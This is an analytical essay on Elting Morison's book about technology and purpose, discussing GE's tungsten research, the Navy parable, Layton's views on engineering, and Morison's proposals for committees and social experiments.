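The laboratory still had a clear purpose. GE wanted a brighter, tougher lamp before its competitors had one, and Whitney's instructions to his staff were as definite as those the canal commissioners gave Benjamin Wright. The company also wanted to keep what it had found, and it sued a rival for infringing Coolidge's patent in *General Electric Co. v. Independent Lamp & Wire Co* (Judge Morris, 1920). The open-ended search came afterward, when Coolidge looked for other uses for his new material. He took tungsten electrical contacts to the engineer Charles Kettering in Dayton, who wanted them for automobile ignitions. He also put a hot tungsten filament into an X-ray tube,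 which gave doctors their first stable, controllable one. These uses met real needs, but nobody had started the research to meet them.

### The ships at sea

Chapter 8, the fifteen-page "The Parable of the Ships at Sea," is the last of the book's historical cases. In a later essay, American Heritage's *Inventing a Modern Navy*, Morison recalled that "some years ago" he had offered the development of the modern Navy as "a kind of parable." He did not name the book, but he most likely meant this chapter. He drew the lesson that anyone who hopes to control a technological system needs both engineering skill and "a clear idea of what you want to use it for." The ships described below come from the essay, and the chapter may have used other examples.

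By the 1890s American yards could build almost any kind of warship, but officers disagreed about whether the fleet should raid enemy commerce, defend harbors or show the flag abroad, so they built every type. The "sea going coastline battleships" had the guns and armor to fight on the open ocean but were too slow and too low in the water to do so in heavy weather. On some ships the openings that let the guns point higher were big enough for four enemy shells to come through together. An eleven-year-old girl who toured one of these ships in 1900 remarked, "The armor is where the guns ain't." The battleship *New Hampshire* carried guns of three large calibers, and firing one set interfered with the others.

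Morison credited the navy's rescue to Alfred Thayer Mahan, a captain on the staff of the Naval War College, who published *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* in 1890. Mahan argued that a navy exists to command the sea and does so by fighting as a fleet. Once officers accepted this, Morison wrote, they could decide what a battleship had to do, what it should therefore look like, and which smaller ships it needed around it. In 1906 the single-caliber, all-big-gun battleship replaced battleships with mixed batteries.

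The story qualifies Morison's earlier one about gunfire, because in the same years the Navy had not agreed on the purpose of the ships that carried the guns.

Mahan's book probably had less effect on ship design than Morison's account implies. Builders laid down the *New Hampshire* in 1905, fifteen years after the book appeared. Morison admitted that Mahan opposed the all-big-gun ship because he feared that captains who could fire from far away would lose the will to close with the enemy. Morison also noted that the engineer Benjamin Isherwood had proposed a fleet to command the sea some thirty years before Mahan, and that nobody had listened, partly because the ships of the time were not good enough. A clear purpose seems to have helped the Navy only once the machinery made it practical.

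### Layton's mirror-image twins

The essay also covers Isherwood's work on steam, which complicates the story of practice giving way to science. In a steam engine, a valve lets steam into the cylinder for part of the stroke and then shuts, and the trapped steam expands and pushes the piston the rest of the way. The inventor E. N. Dickerson applied the known laws of expanding gases directly and concluded that a small amount of steam would do. It took the Navy nine years and three new ships to find out that he was wrong. Isherwood instead measured engines at sea for a decade and then turned the warship *Michigan* into a laboratory, where he could change the conditions one by one. He found the best point to shut off the steam and corrected the theory to match. He published his results in the early 1860s, and engineers abroad read them in six other languages.

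Dickerson applied a general idea from physics and failed, while Isherwood succeeded by building a science of engines from engines themselves. The historian Edwin Layton, who reviewed Morison's book for *Technology and Culture* in 1976, had already argued that engineers commonly worked as Isherwood did. The Society for the History of Technology's *Edwin T. Layton, Jr*, a memorial by his former student Eda Kranakis, sets out the argument. In his 1971 article "Mirror-Image Twins," Layton attacked the view that technology is simply applied science, with scientists producing the ideas and engineers using them. He held that scientists and engineers formed "different communities, each with its own goals and systems of values." By 1900 American engineers were well on their way to becoming the scientists' mirror image. They had their own societies, journals and research, but they gave the highest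 standing to designers of things that worked, whereas scientists gave it to theorists.

Layton extended the argument in "Technology as Knowledge," published in 1974, the same year as Morison's book. He described engineering as a body of knowledge in its own right and observed that engineers often think in shapes and pictures, more like artists than philosophers. In later research on water turbines, he found a tradition of design and testing among millwrights that went back to the eighteenth century. If he was right, engineers had been adding to the reservoir of knowledge for generations before companies hired physicists to do so.

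The making of the filament supports Layton's theory of two separate communities. Coolidge's most important finding was that tungsten worked hot within the right limits becomes flexible when cold. He discovered this with the help of a blacksmith, a rolling mill and a needle maker's machine, not from the chemistry of the day, since chemists believed the metal was not ductile. He presented the result to a society of engineers. His training fits the theory less well, because he belonged to both communities. But his reluctance to leave MIT for a company laboratory suggests that he felt the difference in values that Layton described.

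Morison is more convincing on how companies organized the work. Fritz had built his mill over the objections of his directors and his own workmen, whereas Coolidge had a salary, four technicians, a director who understood the problem, and colleagues such as Langmuir who knew things he did not. GE had made research a regular department of the business, where a physicist could spend years hammering a metal described in textbooks as unworkable.

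## Technology beyond human scale, and Morison's call for experiment

In his last chapter, "Some Notes on Visions," Morison turns from history to the present. Companies such as General Electric had learned to produce new techniques routinely, but he thought the people who had to live with those techniques had never worked out what they wanted from them.

Morison argues that machinery now sets the conditions of daily life, as soil, weather and distance used to do. Its designers aim at greater capacity and efficiency, but nobody has settled what people need from it. He concludes that its power and purpose no longer match, and that engineers keep adding to the power. Kirkus Reviews summarized the book in 1974 as describing a technology with no center and no restraining plan, which people had used to change the world in many ways without pausing to decide what to do with the changes.

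He explained the first two steps more fully in "The Uncertain Relation," his essay in *Modern Technology*, by Baker, Brooks and colleagues (1980), an issue of the journal Daedalus. From the days of Genesis, he wrote, people had to fit their societies into a world they could do little to change. Now they lived inside an engineering system, which they could in principle change to suit the society they wanted. He called this opportunity "more a prospect than a fact." The machinery had "no larger context than itself to work in," so its designers asked how to make it bigger, more efficient or more elegant.

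This is unfair as a description of single machines, since General Electric's customers bought lamps because they wanted light. The argument works better for machines taken together, because nobody chose the combination, even if each machine may serve a purpose that somebody chose. Morison had warned about this in 1966.

Morison had little patience with campaigns against particular harms. He thought an "apocalyptic call to arms" against pollution meant little, and in 1980 he called pollution and the energy shortage "temporary distractions" that people could handle more easily once they had designed a new form of society. This is hard to reconcile with the history he wrote. People who breathe smoke have a need as definite as any canal company's, and they can get the smoke cleaned up without first agreeing on what makes a good life.

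### Questions about needs

Morison wanted people to clarify what they needed. He first asked whether work was a curse, an expression of love, something the body requires, "a neurotic necessity," or just a way to fill the time. He also asked how much abstraction and logic people could tolerate, and how much power they could accept before they abused it.

Morison returned to some of these questions in a 1985 interview with Invention & Technology. On abstraction, he said that a visitor to the Chicago World's Fair of the 1890s could watch a steam engine and understand what it was doing, whereas someone looking at a computer has almost no idea what is going on inside it. On logic, he feared that a structure built only for technical convenience would become a "programmed environment" whose inhabitants lived "in a dronelike way," without the energy to change it. On work, he had come close to an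 answer. He said that high pay and long vacations had proved poor permanent substitutes for satisfaction on the job, and that many people would rather have interesting work than more free time to spend money.

The questions about abstraction, logic and power concern amounts, so there may be a limit that somebody could find by approaching it, but whether work is a curse or a form of love is a different kind of question, with no such limit.

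### Committees of public safety

Morison's remedy was to set up ad hoc "committees of public safety" to coordinate research and engineering. "Ad hoc" suggests that each committee would form around one problem and then break up. The rest of the name suggests an emergency, though coordinating research is a much milder job than those of earlier committees with similar names. American colonists formed committees of safety in the 1770s as royal government collapsed, and France's Committee of Public Safety directed the Terror. Kirkus's short summary does not mention who would appoint the members, what money they would control or whether companies would have to obey the committees.

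Morison's other projects suggest who might sit on such a committee. Project Troy had brought together physicists, economists and an anthropologist. In 1985, while helping the Sloan Foundation bring technology into liberal arts colleges, he proposed giving students and teachers from several fields a piece of society's "unfinished business" to settle together. His example was the kidney dialysis machine, which was then in short supply. The group would consider whether engineers could make a cheaper one, whether the government should pay, who should get the first turn and for how long, and whether the machine sustains life unduly. He wanted to include engineering, economics, government, sociology and philosophy, but he did not mention patients, who know most about living with the machine.

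Walter Rosenblith, who as provost had helped bring Morison back to MIT, made a more definite proposal in the same issue of Daedalus. He suggested workshops in which engineers and other professionals would study case histories and reexamine the design of real systems, some chosen from the agenda of a particular institution, city or region. Rosenblith mainly wanted the participants to learn one another's skills and blind spots. The workshops could advise a city, but he gave them no power to enforce their advice.

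The other half of the remedy was experiment. Morison, who had come to find "vision" too strong a word, told Invention & Technology that people might still find out, "through experiments of some kind," what support system a person needs to become satisfied. He came closest to describing such an experiment when he complained about EPCOT, the Disney park in Florida. Walt Disney had planned a model community there that would try out new technology to learn how to build a clean, safe and attractive city, and would keep changing throughout its life. Morison thought Disney's successors had sensibly built an amusement park instead, because a real experiment would never have earned as much.

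Disney's plan also shows how hard it would be to correct mistakes. His city was to change as new equipment became available, which is the pattern Morison objected to everywhere else. Correcting mistakes requires someone to notice that the residents are badly off and have the authority to change the arrangement, even if no new equipment is available.

In his later statements, Morison did not say who would run the experiments, who would live in them, how long they would last or what result would count as failure. Some of this vagueness was deliberate. He wrote in 1980 that "no man in his right mind" would try to describe the new society in detail. But he could have described a first experiment without describing the society it might lead to.

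Kirkus called the book refreshing, credited Morison with the virtues of both scientist and humanist, and repeated his idea of the committees without asking how they would work. At least six scholarly journals reviewed the book between December 1975 and October 1976. Bruce Sinclair, who taught the history of science and technology at the University of Toronto, reviewed it for the *Business History Review*. Layton's review in *Technology and Culture* and the one in the *Journal of Economic Literature* each ran about three pages. All six were journals of history or economics, so the reviews were unlikely to reach many of the engineers whose work the committees were meant to coordinate.

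### Holley's rule and the measure of art

Morison took the title of his 1980 essay from an 1876 article by the engineer Alexander Holley. Holley wrote that a man could perfect a machine only by entering into it and making it "an enlargement of his own organism." He compared a locomotive driver to a rower who feels his own will extend into the oars. Morison read the passage as both a celebration and a warning that engineers must design machinery so that "a whole man can fit and act comfortably within it," with room for his brain and nerves as well as his spine.

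This is a good rule for the cab of a locomotive, but most people who live with a railroad never drive the engine, and the family beside the track may hate the speed that thrills the driver. Holley's own career raises another difficulty. He wondered what steel meant to society, but he spent his working life on the kind of technical objective that Morison blamed for the disorder of modern life. Morison told Invention & Technology that Holley, a particular favorite of his, had designed nine of the first ten steel-rail works in the country, joining converter, mills and transport into one closed system that greatly increased efficiency.

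Morison cited several thinkers to show how long people had been worried. In about 1880 the physician George Beard blamed American nervousness on the steam engine, the division of labor, the pocket watch and the telegraph, and concluded that civilization was precarious. Henry Adams predicted in 1901 that society would soon "break its damn neck." About twenty years later Lewis Mumford found a deadness at the center of things, and in 1945 Whitehead warned that mankind might nearly exterminate itself. Morison concluded that people had to choose between total disintegration and a new order strong enough to control the machines.

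The evidence from Whitehead and Beard does not support such a stark choice. Whitehead's fear was reasonable in the year of the atomic bomb, but few people in 1980 were troubled by pocket watches, which Beard had thought harmful. Either people had adapted to the machines Beard worried about, or those machines had never been as harmful as he thought. Either way, the limit of what people can bear is harder to find than Morison assumed. An all-or-nothing choice also fits badly with his call for experiment, because experiments are useful when people can recover from several mistakes.

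Morison thought art could provide "quality control" for engineering by showing where size, speed and power became more than people could handle or stand. Social scientists, in his view, had borrowed their methods from the study of the physical world, and their accounts of human beings were too cautious and cool. An artist works on a particular case and keeps sight of what happens to a single person, who may disappear into a statistician's average. Artists also work mostly from what the senses can take in, and therefore at life size. They have to leave things out and arrange the rest, which forces them to decide what matters.

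Morison cited no novel or painting that had ever done this, and he admitted that art's findings were open to varying interpretation. A novelist can show that an assembly line is unbearable to the man who works on it, which no one could learn from the plant's output figures. But the novel will be of little help to a manager deciding between 200 workers and 600.

### Small factories and computer models

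Five years later, Morison told Invention & Technology that he had recently visited a factory where about 180 people ran a process that 500 to 600 people at another factory found difficult to manage. Somebody had told him of research that put the ideal size of a factory, in human, economic and technical terms, at 180 to 200 people. He had also spent time at Volvo in Sweden, which had begun to break up its Detroit-style assembly line into smaller plants and found the smaller groups more effective.

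The comparison between the two factories is weak evidence. Morison did not name them, and the smaller one may have had newer machines, an easier product or better managers. Doing the job with 180 people instead of 600 is also a gain in efficiency, which was the designers' old goal, and it doesn't show that the workers in the smaller factory were happier.

Michael Maccoby, who directed a Harvard program on technology and human development, had reported less encouraging news from Sweden at a conference in April 1979, with Morison present. Baker and colleagues printed the discussion. Maccoby said many Swedes hoped that redesigned work would make people more creative and more involved, and that this would then put other institutions right. He thought they expected too much of the workplace. The craftsmen, he said, were still dissatisfied and looked for fulfillment in leisure, the reverse of what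 Morison later said people wanted.

Morison did not think that people could make the economy smaller just by deciding to, because the drift toward centralization was too strong. They would need "a clear, widely understood view" of what they were trying to accomplish. But he also doubted that they could form such a vision, so he turned to experiment instead.

A computer model lets people try out a change without having to live through its failures. Morison's MIT colleague Jay Forrester, who had designed the magnetic memory used in early computers, moved to the management school and built models of how industrial firms work, then of whole societies. In 1980 Morison had listed mathematical models among the controls that did little more than steer technology along its existing path. In 1985 he supported Forrester's models "as instruments of learning," while warning that they needed more refinement.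 The two positions are compatible, since a model may be a poor guide to policy and still help its builder learn how the parts of a system affect one another. But a model includes only the human needs its builder has already thought of, so running it can't reveal new ones.

### Robert Morison on assessment

By the time the book appeared, the United States had an official method, technology assessment, for trying to weigh a technology's benefits and harms before anyone used it. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences made the first formal case for it in 1969, and Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972.

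Robert S. Morison, the author's brother, argued that this method could not work alone. He traced it to the military, where analysts had chosen targets by comparing cost with effectiveness. In peacetime they compared cost with benefit, so someone had to decide what counted as a benefit. Suppose a society can spend $50,000 to keep a leukemia patient uncomfortably alive for a year, or let twenty taxpayers use the money to take their wives to Bermuda. The analyst can price both choices but can't tell from the prices which is better, or whether happiness is the right thing to add up. Robert Morison thought that answering those questions required the larger vision his brother had asked for.

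He also thought a poor vision could fill the gap, and he gave health as an example. Americans spent about a tenth of their national income on medicine, the share an earlier society had given to the church. Frederick T. Gates, the Baptist minister who shaped the Rockefellers' medical giving, had said that "Health is happiness" and compared the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research to a theological seminary. But doctors in practice define health as the absence of disease, and a person without disease may still have nothing to live for. Robert Morison said people had mistaken health for an end when it was a means.

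The mistake affected public decisions. People wanted clean air and rivers for many reasons, including the look of the mountains and the sight of salmon leaping, but they argued for them on health grounds because that won the most votes. They also tended to treat unusual people as sick. Morison's examples show that a narrow goal can crowd out others. They also show why officials like narrow goals, since a regulator can count cases of lung disease but would struggle to count "satisfied" human beings.

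In 1980, Robert Morison remarked that the Office of Technology Assessment had not yet assessed much technology. The office later produced hundreds of reports before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. It described options and their likely effects to legislators but left the choice of goals to them, so it never tried to supply the missing vision. Its closure doesn't prove him right, because Congress was cutting budgets and the reports might still have been useful. But any committee of public safety that relied on public money would also have risked losing its funding.

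### David and the ordinary mechanisms

Edward E. David Jr., who had been President Nixon's science adviser and now ran Exxon's research company, wrote the essay printed just before Elting Morison's in Daedalus. He thought creating special mechanisms to guide technology would be a mistake because they would separate it from the society it was supposed to serve. He preferred to rely on the integrity and insight of individuals, and on the many ways Western societies already had of making decisions when people disagreed. He distrusted totals and averages, and thought preserving individual choice was far more important than improving some overall index.

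Morison took the opposite view a few pages later. For a century, he wrote, people had relied on the market, legislation, mathematical models and executive skill, and these had mostly helped technology move faster in the direction it was already going.

David's argument is more convincing when people can see what they are getting and can refuse it. A society with many companies, towns and courts also runs many trials at once, without a committee to decide what everyone needs. His case is weaker when the people who decide do not bear the consequences. The Erie Canal's builders moved the marsh digging to the winter only after sickness had deprived them of labor, and they did not take the Iroquois into account at all. David himself complained that companies discounted future benefits so heavily that they neglected long-term research. The ordinary mechanisms evidently need some correction, but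 a committee would not necessarily do better.

### Experiments without a standard

Canal builders could learn from a leak because they already knew that a canal was supposed to hold water. An experimenter who compares two ways of running a factory has to decide what to measure, and that choice can determine the result. Volvo's smaller plants did well when judged by effective production. Maccoby asked whether work had fulfilled people, and by that test Sweden's efforts were disappointing. Further experiments could improve either measurement, but they could not show which one should count.

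Experiments may be able to begin without a complete vision. People often know what they can't stand before they can say what they want, and Robert Morison noted that experts had found it easier to discuss technology's drawbacks than its positive purposes. If operators who watch dials all day make more mistakes, fall ill or quit, an experimenter has learned something about how much abstraction people can tolerate. Elting Morison's question about power is more dangerous to test, because the experimenter finds the limit only when somebody abuses the power. This method can't answer his question about the meaning of work.

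The standard Morison suggested, a satisfied human being, conflicts with his fear of a dronelike people, because drones might tell an interviewer that they were perfectly satisfied. The economist Albert Hirschman raised a related problem at the 1979 conference. He had heard many stories of people in Latin American slums who preferred a television to a balanced diet for their children. He thought people did not calmly choose among such inventions but were taken over by them and regretted it later. A short trial would therefore record people's enthusiasm but end before they felt any regret.

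Yet experiment has one advantage over asking people for their vision, because people who can't imagine another way of living may still be able to judge one they have tried. When Robert Morison taught a class that used his brother's book, he spent most of his time explaining that a different vision of the world was possible, and the students barely responded. But someone who has spent a year in a plant of 180 and a year in a plant of 600 can say which he would go back to, and why, without a theory of human nature.

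That comparison is possible only while both plants exist. Langdon Winner, a political scientist at MIT, told the same conference that a society is freest to choose when a technology first appears, and that the choice soon "gets set in steel or concrete." A company that has paid for its plant of 600 has little reason to build one for 180 just to find out which its workers prefer.
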